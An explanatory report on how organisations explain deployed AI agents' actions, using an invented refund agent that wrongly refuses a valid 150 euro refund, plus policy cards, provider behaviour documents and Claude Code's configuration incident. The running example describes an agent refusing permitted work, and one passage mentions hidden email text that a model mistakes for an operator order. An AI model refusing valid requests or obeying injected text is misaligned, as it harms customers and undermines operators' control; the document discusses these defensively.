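# Explaining why a deployed AI agent acts as it does: documented constraints, ownership and visible configuration

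## What an organisation has to explain about its agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs inside a software loop. The model reads a task and picks an action, such as a database search or an email. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks another, until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. Companies use agents to write code, file expenses and answer customers. Nobody fixes the sequence of steps in advance, which makes agents useful but also makes it hard to work out afterwards why one took a particular step.

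The operator, the organisation that deploys and runs an agent, has to explain the agent's actions to customers, managers, auditors and occasionally a court. Most operators rent their model from a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and cannot inspect its internals. They therefore have to base their explanations on the instructions they wrote, the permissions they granted, the records they kept, and any tests they can run afterwards.

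In an invented example, an online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. The agent may refund up to 200 euros on its own and must pass larger requests to staff. This works for months. Then a customer returns a 150 euro coffee machine, on time and undamaged, and the agent refuses the refund, even though the request was valid under the shop's policy. The customer complains, and the support team reads the agent's reply, but nobody can say why the agent wrote it.

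### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists four components of an agent: the model; the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails the model works under; the tools it can use; and the environment it runs in, including the files and systems it can access. In the company's view, behaviour depends on all four, so a well-trained model can still go wrong in a badly configured harness.

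To trace a single action, an operator needs a finer breakdown. Prompts, files and permissions are often kept in different places, and different people change them, so it helps to use "harness" for the software alone and count the rest separately. That gives seven parts, each of which could have produced the shop's refusal.

| Part | What it is | How it could lead to the refused refund |
|---|---|---|
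| Model | The trained language model, in a particular version | The provider swaps in a new version, which takes a stricter view of what counts as undamaged |
| Harness | The software that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results | It shortens a long conversation and drops the message with the delivery date |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before the customer's messages | Someone added a line about being strict with late returns, and the model applies it to a return that was on time |
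| Configuration files | Text files that the agent reads at the start of a session, as coding agents do with AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | A file of refund rules still contains last year's shorter deadline |
| Tools | Services the agent can call, here the order database and the payment system | The database returns the purchase date where the agent expects the delivery date |
| Permissions | What the surrounding software lets the agent do | An update cuts the payment limit to 100 euros, the payment fails, and the model reports the failure as a refusal |
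| Retrieved data | Documents, web pages and messages that the agent fetches during the run | A search of the help pages brings up the policy for another country |

Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, collects evidence that the software around the model, called the harness, can change the outcome by itself. WildClawBench tests long tasks with real tools such as browsers, email and file systems. When the harness is swapped but the task and files stay the same, the results change. In an older experiment, GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of a set of coding problems without an iterative loop around it and 95.1% with one. With the loop, it outperformed the stronger GPT-4 answering in a single attempt. Liu concludes that the model and harness should be assessed together. The results are success rates over many tasks, so they do not show that the harness caused any particular odd decision.

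Anthropic's trouble with its coding agent, Claude Code, comes closer to that. In March and April 2026 users complained that the agent had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the model. On 4 March the company lowered the default "reasoning effort", a setting for how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. On 26 March it shipped an update that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the update cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less of its record of why it had made earlier choices, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool calls. On 16 April the company added a line to the system prompt that asked for at most 25 words between tool calls and, for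 most tasks, at most 100 words in the final answer. The line had passed several weeks of internal tests. One test showed a 3% drop only when engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests.

Each change reached different users at a different time, so together they looked like a general but uneven decline, which Anthropic could not at first distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems, and two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. Finding the cause of that bug alone took more than a week, even though Anthropic had trained the model, written the harness and the prompt, and kept the full history of changes to all of them. An organisation that gets most of these parts from suppliers would have noticed only that its agent was behaving strangely.

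### Three questions inside one

When someone asks why an agent refused a request, the organisation has to explain what instructions and permissions the agent had, what it did, and what made it do that. Each of these needs its own kind of evidence, and good evidence on one does not settle the others.

The evidence for instructions and permissions is the configuration in force at the minute of the refusal, including the model version, settings, prompts, files, tools and access rights. Today's versions may differ. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners at companies that are expanding their use of agents. Several of the requests they heard were for this kind of context, such as who the user was, how the agent had logged in and which permissions were active when it made the decision. (Both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software,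 so they probably have an interest in record-keeping.) It also matters whether a rule is only a sentence in the prompt, which the model may fail to follow, or a limit in the payment software, which applies whatever the model writes. In the shop's case, the configuration would show either that the refund was within the rules and the agent departed from them, or that somebody had left an old rule in place and the agent followed it.

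The evidence of what an agent did is the trace, the ordered record of one run with its inputs, outputs, tool calls and results. Explanation methods for earlier AI systems are little help in explaining a run, because they deal with a single output. SHAP and LIME, two of the best known, score how much each feature of an input contributed to one prediction. An agent's run is a sequence of states, actions and results, and an explanation has to cover why the agent took each action when it did, given the other actions open to it.

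Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, tried both approaches on two sets of agent tasks, one of them in airline customer service. The scoring methods showed which general habits were associated with success across many runs, but could not reliably identify which rule a particular failed run had broken. The researchers then gave a language model the full trace of each run, without the outcome, and had it mark the agent's errors on a checklist. This did locate the breakdown in individual runs. The most common problem was confusion about the state of the task, such as which steps the agent had already taken. It was 2.7 times more prevalent in failed runs and cut the probability of success by 49%. A checklist like this shows where a run went wrong but not why. An agent that mixes up two orders may have a weak model, or a harness that dropped half the conversation.

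The organisation still has to explain the cause, which neither the configuration nor the trace contains. Suppose the shop's trace shows that the agent fetched another country's refund policy and then refused. The model might have refused anyway, and the only way to find out is to run the same case many times without that page, since a model can give different answers to the same input. The reasoning the model wrote just before refusing may not give the cause either. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that such text is a self-report and can differ from what drove the behaviour, especially where tool results or stored memory dominate the later steps. They would check each stated intention against the action and the tool output that followed it.

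### Why this and not that

Even "what made it refuse?" is too loose to answer well, because nearly everything in the agent contributed to the refusal somehow. The agent could not have made a decision without the order database, for example, but nobody would offer that as the explanation. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out what people want when they ask why. They ask why one thing happened instead of another, and Miller calls the alternative they have in mind the foil. They expect one or two causes, selected from a possibly endless list. They find statistics unsatisfying without a cause, so telling the shop's customer that the agent wrongly refuses one request in fifty would not help. They also treat an explanation as part of a conversation, in which the explainer has to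 guess what the listener already believes.

Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, built a program on this idea. They start from the psychologist Denis Hilton's remark that every why-question "has an implicit *rather than* built into it". Someone who asks why a car took road A is asking why it took road A instead of another route. To answer, we suppose that the car had taken the other route and work out what would have gone wrong. If it would have arrived later, for example, then it took road A to save time.

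Their program draws up hospital rosters under twenty rules, and each broken rule adds penalty points. Leaving one nurse on a night shift that needs three adds 7 (a base of 5, plus 2 for the missing nurses). Splitting a nurse's two weekly days off adds 3. When a user asks about an assignment, the program constructs a roster without it and reports the penalties that roster would incur as the reason. The answer is trustworthy because the program does choose by adding up penalties. A language model keeps no such list, so the operator of the refund agent can ask the same kind of question but has to find the answer by experiment.

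The form is worth borrowing because different foils lead to different causes. If the question is why the agent refused rather than paid, the cause may be an old deadline in the rules file. If the question is why it refused rather than passing the request to a member of staff, the cause may be that its instructions mention staff only for sums above 200 euros and give it nowhere to send a doubtful case below that. If the question is why it refused this request when it had paid for the same coffee machine a week earlier, the cause is something that differed between the two runs, which the shop can compare. All of these answers could be true at once, and each calls for a different fix.

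Which foil matters depends on who is asking. An engineer will usually want the comparison with last week, since it narrows the search for a cause. The head of customer service wants to know why no person saw the case, and how many others got the same reply. The customer compares the refusal with what the website promised. A regulator is more likely to ask whether the shop routinely refuses valid refunds. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, recommends descriptions that fit the reader's role, knowledge and skill. Elsayed and Jones similarly found that, inside companies, executives want to know who owns an agent and how risky it is, while builders and security staff want details of its tools and permissions.

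An organisation that may choose which true cause to mention will be tempted to pick the least embarrassing one, such as "a technical error in the order database" rather than "we forgot to update our rules". Fitting the answer to the listener is fine so long as each version rests on the same evidence and someone else can check it.

### Auditability, legibility and interpretability

The terms for these demands have no settled meanings, and people often use them interchangeably. NIST defines transparency as the extent to which people who deal with an AI system can get information about the system and its outputs, whether or not they know they are dealing with one. The shop is partly transparent if its customers can find out that an agent handles refunds and is allowed to pay up to 200 euros.

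Auditability means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during a run and after it. Legibility means that the people concerned can understand the agent's plan, its choice of tools and its intermediate steps. An organisation can easily have one without the other. A complete log of the refund run might fill four hundred lines of machine-readable records, which an engineer could check entry by entry but the head of customer service could not understand. Anyone could read a fluent paragraph from the agent about its reasons, but nobody could verify it from the text alone.

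Researchers mostly use "interpretability" for work that explains a model's behaviour from the computations inside it, while NIST uses it for the meaning of a system's output in light of the system's purpose. In NIST's scheme, transparency covers "what happened", explainability covers "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers "why", including what the decision means to the user. The NIST sense is close to legibility, and the shop could meet it with a clear and accurate account of the refusal. Meeting the researchers' sense requires access to the model's internals, which the shop does not have. A contract or guideline that asks for an "interpretable" agent could mean either, so operators should check which is intended.

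Elsayed and Jones argue that agents shift the need from interpretability (understanding models) to auditability (tracking actions). In their survey of 370 executives with a say in AI governance, 76.1% rated transparent audit trails as critical or highly critical, and 80.2% said the same of automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy. Auditability seems right as a first priority. With a good trace and a copy of the permissions, the shop can establish that the refund was due, pay the customer the same day and show an auditor how it handled the complaint. But it still won't know whether the agent will refuse the next valid request for 150 euros.

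## Writing an agent's constraints down

The shop's 200 euro refund limit is probably recorded in several places, including the system prompt, the payment software, the staff handbook and the email in which the finance director chose the figure. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) describes the same problem in larger organisations, where contracts, risk registers and process documents each hold some of an agent's obligations. Over time the copies come to differ, and after an incident people argue about which one was the rule. An operator that wants to be able to explain its agent's actions has to decide in advance which copy is authoritative.

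### What to record about each rule

A constraint is any rule about what an agent must, may or must not do. To explain an action by pointing to a constraint, the operator needs seven facts about it. For the refund limit, they might look like this.

| Fact | Entry for the refund limit |
|---|---|
| Rule | The agent may refund up to 200 euros by itself and passes anything larger to staff |
| Scope | The refund agent on the shop's website; card payments only, no vouchers or exchanges |
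| Reason | Most false claims the shop has seen were for more than 200 euros, and staff can spot many of them from the photos |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Means of applying it | A ceiling in the payment software, plus a sentence in the system prompt so that the agent knows when to hand over |
| Evidence of compliance | A log entry for every payment with the order number, the amount, the total already refunded and, above 200 euros, the person who approved it |
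| Review | Every six months, and whenever the returns policy changes |

People who write down an agent's constraints tend to leave out the reasons for them. Suppose a customer asks why a 210 euro refund took a week, and the shop answers that the limit is 200 euros. The customer then asks why it is 200. If the finance director who set the limit has left and the email explaining it is gone, the shop can only repeat that the rule exists.

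The reason for a rule also settles cases that its wording leaves open. Suppose a customer returns two toasters from one order, at 120 euros each. This could count as one refund of 240 euros or two of 120. If the limit is there to catch fraud, the total counts and staff should see the case. If it is there so that staff can inspect expensive appliances, each toaster counts separately and the agent can pay. Without the reason, the shop cannot tell whether an agent that paid for both made a mistake, or when a rule is no longer needed. For example, if the payment company has since started screening for fraud, a limit meant to catch fraud may now only delay honest customers.

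*AGENTSUS03-BP03 Maintain comprehensive specifications for agents and agentic systems*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, also recommends that each agent have a specification of its business purpose, boundaries, decision criteria and escalation paths, meaning the people to whom it passes cases it should not decide. One mistake it lists is keeping an agent's configuration as code without the business reasoning behind it. AWS sells the tools it recommends for this work, but writing down a reason requires no special tools. The reason for a limit should be recorded and dated when the limit is set, because someone who reconstructs it after a complaint will probably find one that flatters the shop.

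### Instructions and enforced limits

The model may fail to follow the sentence in the system prompt, which is a written instruction, but the ceiling in the payment software is an enforced constraint that holds whatever the model writes.

A written instruction and a ceiling enforced by the payment service give the operator different explanations afterwards. If the shop had only the instruction and the agent paid out 300 euros, the shop could say "we told it not to". That shows what the shop intended, but the shop still has to find out why the agent paid. With the ceiling in place, the shop can say "it could not have" and prove this from the payment service's settings and logs, without knowing anything about the model. This holds even if a customer hides text in an email that the model mistakes for an order from the shop. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production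 AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design in which software blocks the resulting action if the agent lacks the authority for it, however persuasive the hidden text was.

Still, "it could not" covers only the route that the software checks. If the agent can also issue gift vouchers, and nobody has set a limit on those, it can hand over 300 euros that way. It may also be able to split the sum, because most access-control software judges each request on its own, so two payments of 150 euros both pass a limit of 200. Tallam lists this failure to consider earlier requests among five reasons why existing access-control software does not suit agents, and gives a more serious example in which an agent reads a confidential file and later sends a message outside the company, each step being permissible by itself. Tallam proposes a checkpoint that keeps track of the session. Besides allowing or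 denying a request, it can pause the agent, pass the case to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify or defer the request, or roll back an action already taken. Tallam has built the core of this checkpoint, which reaches a decision in a few microseconds, but has not yet tried the full design on a live agent benchmark. To stop split payments, the shop needs only a ceiling on the running total for each order.

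A payment ceiling would not have helped the customer with the coffee machine, though, because it can only block payments, and the agent's error was a message. Tallam says explicitly that such controls govern what an agent may do, not what the model writes. The shop could work around this by making refusal an action. To refuse a refund, the agent would have to call a tool named, say, `refuse_refund`. The software would send every such call to a member of staff, and the customer would receive a decision only from the software. The model could still write something discouraging in the chat, but it could no longer close the case.

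Enforced limits can also produce behaviour that looks like the model's choice, as when the model's output describes a blocked payment as a refusal. The software should therefore log which rule blocked the action and return that information to the agent. Otherwise the trace will show a refusal, and people will look for the cause in the model first.

In practice, most important rules need both forms. The ceiling guarantees that the agent can't pay a large refund, and the sentence lets it pass the request to staff instead of trying to pay and failing.

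### Model, system, agent and policy cards

The AI industry has several standard documents with confusingly similar names. A model card describes a trained model: its intended use, the data its developer tested it on, its scores and its known limitations. A system card covers the model as the company releases it, including the risks the company found and what it did about them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), for example, names system cards as a place where Anthropic will report how its model Claude departs from the company's intentions. Providers write both kinds of card and give every customer the same text, so neither can mention one customer's 200 euro limit.

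An agent card comes from the operator. The practitioners who asked Elsayed and Jones for one wanted something like a nutrition label, with these fields:

- the owner or deployer
- the developer
- a risk assessment
- interacting entities, meaning the tools and outside services the agent connects to
- inputs and outputs
- direct abilities
- expected behaviours
- autonomy level, for example limited to a task, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous
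- evidence of least privilege, meaning proof that the agent has only the access it needs and has not inherited everything its creator can open

Elsayed and Jones suggest that governance software should fill in the card from the platform the agent runs on and keep adding new test results, because a card written once soon goes out of date. That should work for tools and permissions, which software can read directly. A person still has to write the expected behaviours, the field most likely to matter in a complaint.

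A policy card, which Mavračić proposed in October 2025, is a machine-readable file of the rules that bind one deployed agent.

| Document | Author | What a reader can learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Provider | What the model is for and how it scored in tests | Everything about the operator's use of it |
| System card | Provider | Which risks the provider found in the released system, and its safeguards | The operator's prompt, tools and rules |
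| Agent card | Operator | Who owns the agent, what it can reach and how far it acts alone | The exact conditions for each action |
| Policy card | Operator | Which actions the agent may take, when, and what proof it must leave | The reasons for the rules, and anything that needs judgement |

The head of customer service could learn from an agent card that the refund agent can reach the payment system and acts semi-autonomously. Only the policy card would include the 200-euro threshold and what should happen above it.

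### How a Policy Card works

The card has ten sections and is written in JSON, a plain-text format that software can read. Mavračić publishes a schema, a formal template that specifies which fields a valid card has.

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| `meta` | Name, version, owner, dates of creation, review and validity |
| `scope` | The application, the people concerned and the countries whose law applies |
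| `applicable_policies` | The laws and company policies behind the card |
| `controls` | The rules on actions, and exceptions to them |
| `obligations` | Things that must always happen under stated conditions, such as a notice to the customer |
| `monitoring` | Events to log, warning signals, how long to keep the logs and how often to review them |
| `kpis_thresholds` | Performance targets, and failures that trigger an immediate review |
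| `change_management` | Who approves a change and how to undo it |
| `assurance_mapping` | Codes linking the card to the NIST framework, the ISO 42001 management standard and the EU AI Act |
| `references` | Links to model cards, risk assessments and similar documents |

Each rule in `controls` has an identifier and five parts: a subject (who acts), an action, a resource (what the action affects), a condition and an effect. The effect can be to allow the action, deny it, or require escalation, which means a person must approve it first. A rule can also list the evidence that must go into the log. In Mavračić's example for a bank, an agent may make a payment of up to 2,000 if the customer has passed the identity check, the risk score is below 0.70, and the payee is not new, among other conditions. The payment requires escalation if the risk score is 0.70 or more, and is denied if the customer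 fails the identity check.

The shop's refund limit comes out as two rules.

| Identifier | Subject | Action | Resource | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `AR-REFUND-ALLOW` | refund agent | issue_refund | order | `refund_total_eur <= 200` | allow |
| `AR-REFUND-ESCALATE` | refund agent | issue_refund | order | `refund_total_eur > 200` | require_escalation |

The condition uses the order total, so the agent cannot split a large refund, and the refund for the two toasters goes to staff. The sentence in the prompt had left open whether to use the total, and writing the rule in this form forced that decision.

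The rules also show a gap in the shop's policy. The refund for the coffee machine meets the condition of the first rule, so the agent was allowed to pay it but not required to. An agent that refuses every refund breaks neither rule. The shop also needs an entry under `obligations` that requires the agent to either pay the refund for each valid return or pass the case to staff. I suspect many operators write only the permissions because they worry most about an agent that does too much.

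Exceptions let an operator depart from a rule for a limited time. Each has an approver, a justification and a period of validity. Mavračić's card for a medical triage assistant has one for remote clinics that lasts 12 hours and requires the approval of two people and a call-back reference. The shop might raise its limit to 300 euros for the 14 days around Christmas, when few staff are at work. Anyone who later asked about a 280 euro payment on 27 December could then find the reason in the exception. The schema checks only that the period is a whole number followed by m, h, d or y, so it would accept an exception of 99 years.

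A program called a validator checks each card, and an operator can set up its release process so that a faulty card stops the deployment. The validator checks that:

- every required section is present and there are no undefined fields
- identifiers and dates have the right format, and each effect is one of the three
- the card does not expire before it takes effect
- the shop keeps its logs at least as long as the interval between reviews
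- the evidence fields in the rules and obligations match the fields in the log
- the card names at least one critical failure, and at least one code for each outside framework

These checks catch careless mistakes, but they do little to test whether the rules make sense. Under the bank's three printed rules, for example, a payment of 500 to a new payee with every risk check clean fits none of them, because the payee is too new for the first rule and the sum is too small for escalation. A small payment to a familiar payee from an unexpected location fits two, one that allows it and one that requires escalation. The full card may have further rules that deal with this, but none of the checks on Mavračić's list looks for gaps or overlaps. Nor do they cover the conditions, which the schema treats as ordinary text, so a card with the typo `refnud_total_eur` would pass. The documentation for Cedar,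 a language from Amazon for access rules that software can enforce, gives an example of this kind of typo. Cedar's validator is designed to catch it because it has a record of which attributes exist.

The requirement for framework codes could even do harm. To get a valid card, a shop that has never looked at ISO 42001 must enter a code for it, and no program can check whether the shop meets the clause the code refers to.

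### What the Policy Card leaves open

Mavračić reports no trial on running agents. He gives example cards for the bank, the triage assistant and a military planner for drone missions, and the only check on them was that the validator accepted them. Translating the rules into languages that enforcement software can run, such as Cedar, is left to future work. The examples show that one format can hold quite different rules, but it is unknown whether a card prevents violations or helps anyone explain one.

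It is also unclear how far the card is an enforced constraint. Mavračić describes a gateway that reads the card and blocks forbidden actions, and also an agent that reads its own card and checks itself before it acts. An agent that checks itself has only a written instruction in JSON, so the operator can again say only "we told it not to". One of the bank's targets allows at most 1% of payment attempts to end in a breach of the policy, which suggests that Mavračić does not expect perfect enforcement. Such a target would make little sense if a gateway stopped every breach. An operator who tells an auditor that its agent "operates under a Policy Card" should also say which program reads the card.

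Rules have no field for a reason. In the shortened schema that Mavračić prints, a rule may contain only the parts listed above, so the validator would reject a card whose author added a "reason" field to one. Only exceptions come with a justification. This seems backwards for explanation, since the shop could record why it allows 14 days at Christmas but not why it set the limit that applies for the rest of the year. Ownership is also recorded for the whole card, not for each rule, although finance might own the refund limit and the legal department the wording of refusals. Both problems are easy to fix. Mavračić has put the schema in the public domain, so an operator can add the fields, or keep reasons and owners in a separate document under the same rule identifiers.

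Rules that need judgement are harder to write down. Suppose the shop also wants its agent to "be fair to repeat customers". Mavračić proposes turning ethical commitments into thresholds that software can measure, with a priority tag for cases where they conflict with performance goals. The shop could give seven extra days to anyone with five or more past orders. Software can check that, but a customer with four orders who spent the week in hospital would get no extra days, and most people would call that unfair. The shop could instead aim to refuse repeat customers no more often than new ones. This would reveal a bias over thousands of decisions, but not whether any single refusal was fair. Or the shop could send doubtful cases to staff, but something has to decide which cases are doubtful. The triage card requires escalation when a confidence score falls below 0.8. If the model produces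 that score, the rule still depends on the model's judgement.

So the fairness rule will have to stay a written instruction, at least in part, and what matters is how to write it well.

### Precise rules and explained principles

Model providers face this problem on a much larger scale. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how they want their models to behave, the Model Spec and Claude's constitution respectively, and train their models towards it. The shop's system prompt adds to what the provider has already taught the model, so a refusal may come from a rule the shop never wrote.

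The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority in what OpenAI calls the chain of command. OpenAI's hard rules come first, and neither developers (operators, in the terms used here) nor users can override them. Below those are defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why so much is written down. A public text lets people tell whether a surprising behaviour is a bug or intended, and gives research, legal and product staff a specific text to debate. It also makes behaviour more predictable, since a model rarely knows a user's full situation and would otherwise have to guess. OpenAI rejects the objection that a clever enough model could work out the right behaviour from "be helpful and safe", because intelligence does not determine how to trade one value against another. If that were the only rule, people could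 not debate where the limits lie, and the model would decide.

Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, generally prefers to explain the relevant considerations and let the model weigh them, because rules fail in unforeseen situations. Askell and colleagues grant that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder for a manipulative user to get round. They favour rules where errors would have severe consequences, where the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. They also worry that training a model to follow a narrow rule could teach it a broader lesson. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even where this did not serve the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is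 talking to.

Lawyers would recognise this as the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 is a rule, and a duty to drive at a safe speed is a standard. In an article discussed in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Yuval Shany and three co-authors class the constitution as mostly standards and argue that the choice affects much more than drafting style.

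The two documents have since become somewhat more alike. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that the company wanted the new structure to explain why the model should act as it does, and that it dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* likens the change to Anthropic's approach. Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, which compares the old and new texts and argues that the Spec still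 consists of principles and rules of action, while the constitution is about character, and that the gap has if anything widened. Mowshowitz seems right about the structure, since the chain of command is basically unchanged, but OpenAI now gives more of its reasons, a practice an operator would want to copy.

Precise rules make an agent's behaviour easier to explain afterwards. OpenAI wants people to be able to point to a text when a behaviour surprises them, and a standard gives them less to point to. The shop can easily show that a 300 euro payment broke its limit, but whether a refusal was "fair" is open to argument. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that relying on judgement sacrifices some predictability, transparency and ease of evaluation. Their argument about training, which they present as Anthropic's present understanding, does not carry over directly to operators, because it concerns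 what a model learns in training and the shop only writes a prompt. The shop could test whether adding a reason to its prompt improves the agent's decisions, but should not assume that it does.

Neither document is evidence of what a model did. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of its current models, and lists several ways training can fall short of it. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. If the refund agent runs on one of these models, the shop can cite the provider's document to argue that a refusal went against the provider's guidance, but not to show what caused the refusal.

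The Model Spec offers a practical model for the fairness rule. For grey areas, OpenAI lists considerations to balance and adds short examples of a good and a bad response close to the boundary. It also has a test for whether a rule has enough substance, which is that one reader should be able to answer a realistic request in a way that another reader recognises as following or breaking the rule. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples in the new version are too easy to teach anything about hard cases, a mistake worth avoiding.

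The shop might write that it wants to keep its regular customers, who bring in most of its sales, and that the agent should consider how late the return is, whether the item can go back on the shelf, and how often the customer has sent things back. The agent should accept an unopened kettle that a customer of six years returns ten days late, refuse the same customer's fifth late return this year, and pass anything in between to staff. In some cases, two employees would still disagree about how much weight to give a listed consideration. In many others, they could tell the customer whether a refusal was within the rule, even before anyone knew what had caused the model to write it.

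## Showing which configuration was in force

A rule about repeat customers helps to explain a refusal only if the agent had that rule when it refused. Suppose the shop's agent turned down the coffee machine at 14:10 on a Tuesday, a colleague rewrote the returns rules on Wednesday, and the complaint reached the support team on Friday. Anyone who opens the prompt on Friday will see the new rules instead of the ones the agent had when it refused. The shop has to recover the configuration in force on Tuesday at 14:10. Old copies of the prompt are not enough, because the full configuration is assembled only when a run starts and can grow during the run.

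### How a run's configuration comes together

Claude Code is a good example because Anthropic documents it in detail. A course at the University of Maryland sorts Claude Code's configuration files by what the agent should know, what it may do and what it can use. These files make up only some of the layers of its configuration.

| Layer | What it adds | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider defaults | The model version and the reasoning effort | The provider, unless someone sets them |
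| System prompt | Standing instructions | The provider in a finished product such as Claude Code, the operator in an agent it builds itself |
| Surroundings | The date, the operating system, the working folder, recent changes to the code | The harness, automatically |
| Configuration files | Project rules and personal preferences in CLAUDE.md files, plus notes the agent has saved for itself | The team, each user and the agent |
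| Tool list | Descriptions of the tools and outside services the agent can call | The operator and the user |
| Permissions and settings | What the agent may read, run or change | Company administrators, the team and the user |
| Instructions on demand | Skills (instructions for one kind of task) and rules for particular folders, which load only when the agent needs them | The team |

Some of these layers change without anyone at the operator editing them. *Anatomy of a Claude Code Session* (2026) lists the facts that the harness collects afresh for every session, so two sessions on different days never start from exactly the same input. The agent also saves notes based on a user's earlier corrections, and Claude Code loads them with CLAUDE.md at the start of each conversation. Anthropic describes both as context, not enforced configuration. A developer may trace an agent's odd behavior to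 a note the agent wrote itself.

Defaults can also change. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 has five levels of reasoning effort and uses "high" unless someone picks another, so a team that never sets the level leaves the choice to Anthropic.

The refund agent has a simpler version of the same layers: the provider's default effort, the shop's system prompt, today's date, a file of refund rules, two tools, a 200 euro ceiling, and any help pages it fetches during the conversation.

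### Why no single file shows the result

The same setting can appear at five levels in Claude Code. Anthropic ranks the company's managed settings first, then options typed when starting a session, then a developer's private settings for one project, then the team's shared settings, then the developer's general preferences. If the team's file names one model and a developer started a session with another, that session ran on the developer's choice.

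Even the top level can have several sources. Anthropic's *Managed settings*, a guide for company administrators, explains that a policy can come from Anthropic's servers, from the software that manages company laptops, from a file on each machine or, on Windows, from the registry. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and skips most of what is in the others, without a warning. For example, a company might put a file on every laptop that stops the agent from reading two folders of passwords. If another department later sends out a server policy that only sets which model people use, Claude Code follows that policy and ignores the file. An auditor who opened the file would wrongly conclude that the agent was still blocked from reading the passwords.

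A few settings follow other rules. If several sources cap the reasoning effort, the lowest cap applies. For login settings, the laptop's policy overrides the server's. An administrator can also tell Claude Code to merge all the sources. The rules also depend on where the session runs. A session in Anthropic's cloud can't read a file on a laptop, and Cowork, a related agent in Anthropic's desktop app, never fetches the policy from the company's admin console. One employee could therefore work under different rules in different sessions.

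Claude Code can report some of this. The command `/status` lists the sources it used and skipped, and `/context` lists what it loaded. CLAUDE.md files in subfolders load only on demand, and Anthropic notes that they don't appear in the `/context` breakdown. Anthropic's *Debug your config* describes a safe mode, which starts a session with the user's own customisations switched off. If odd behaviour persists there, the user's files are probably not the cause. These commands help someone working in a live session, but the shop's agent was running unattended when it refused the refund.

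The provider's part of the configuration is harder to see. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, software developer Willison (2026) compares the prompts Anthropic publishes for its consumer apps. He asked Claude Fable 5.1 when it would end a conversation with an abusive user. The model described a procedure that isn't in the published prompt and attributed it to extra blocks the app adds for features such as memory and web search. A model's description of its own input is weak evidence, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, also notes that the published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools.

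### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

In its account of the complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic attributes them to three changes, which it found hard to tell apart largely because of their timing.

| Change | In effect | Whom it affected | Why the checks let it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | People who kept the default | Tests showed slightly worse answers and much less waiting, and Anthropic accepted the trade |
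| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions that had sat idle for over an hour | It arose only in such sessions, and another change hid it in most command-line sessions |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | People using any of three models | The tests before release were too narrow |

Between 26 March and 7 April, a developer could have experienced the lower effort, the lost reasoning, both or neither, depending on their settings and whether they had taken a long break. From 10 to 16 April, none of the changes was active. The length limit then took effect on the same day that a new model, Opus 4.7, was released, so developers who noticed worse code that week could easily have blamed the model by mistake.

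Anthropic had lowered the default effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. It announced the change in an in-product message and later added reminders that people could change the setting. Most stayed on medium and reported that the agent felt less intelligent. The change was public from the start, but that alone didn't help users connect the setting with the agent's behavior.

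The bug came from an attempt to save money and time. Anthropic caches the processed beginning of a conversation to make the next request cheaper, but clears the cache after a period of inactivity. Someone who returns after an hour has to pay for processing the whole conversation again, so the engineers wanted to send less of it. If the user then sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the repeated clearing of reasoning removed even the reasoning from the current turn. The bug that made the agent forgetful also caused each later request to miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

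The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and staff who used the product every day. Anthropic later ran its own review tool on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

By removing prompt lines one at a time, engineers found a 3% drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This kind of comparison needs repeated runs to be reliable. Anthropic withdrew the length limit in its next release.

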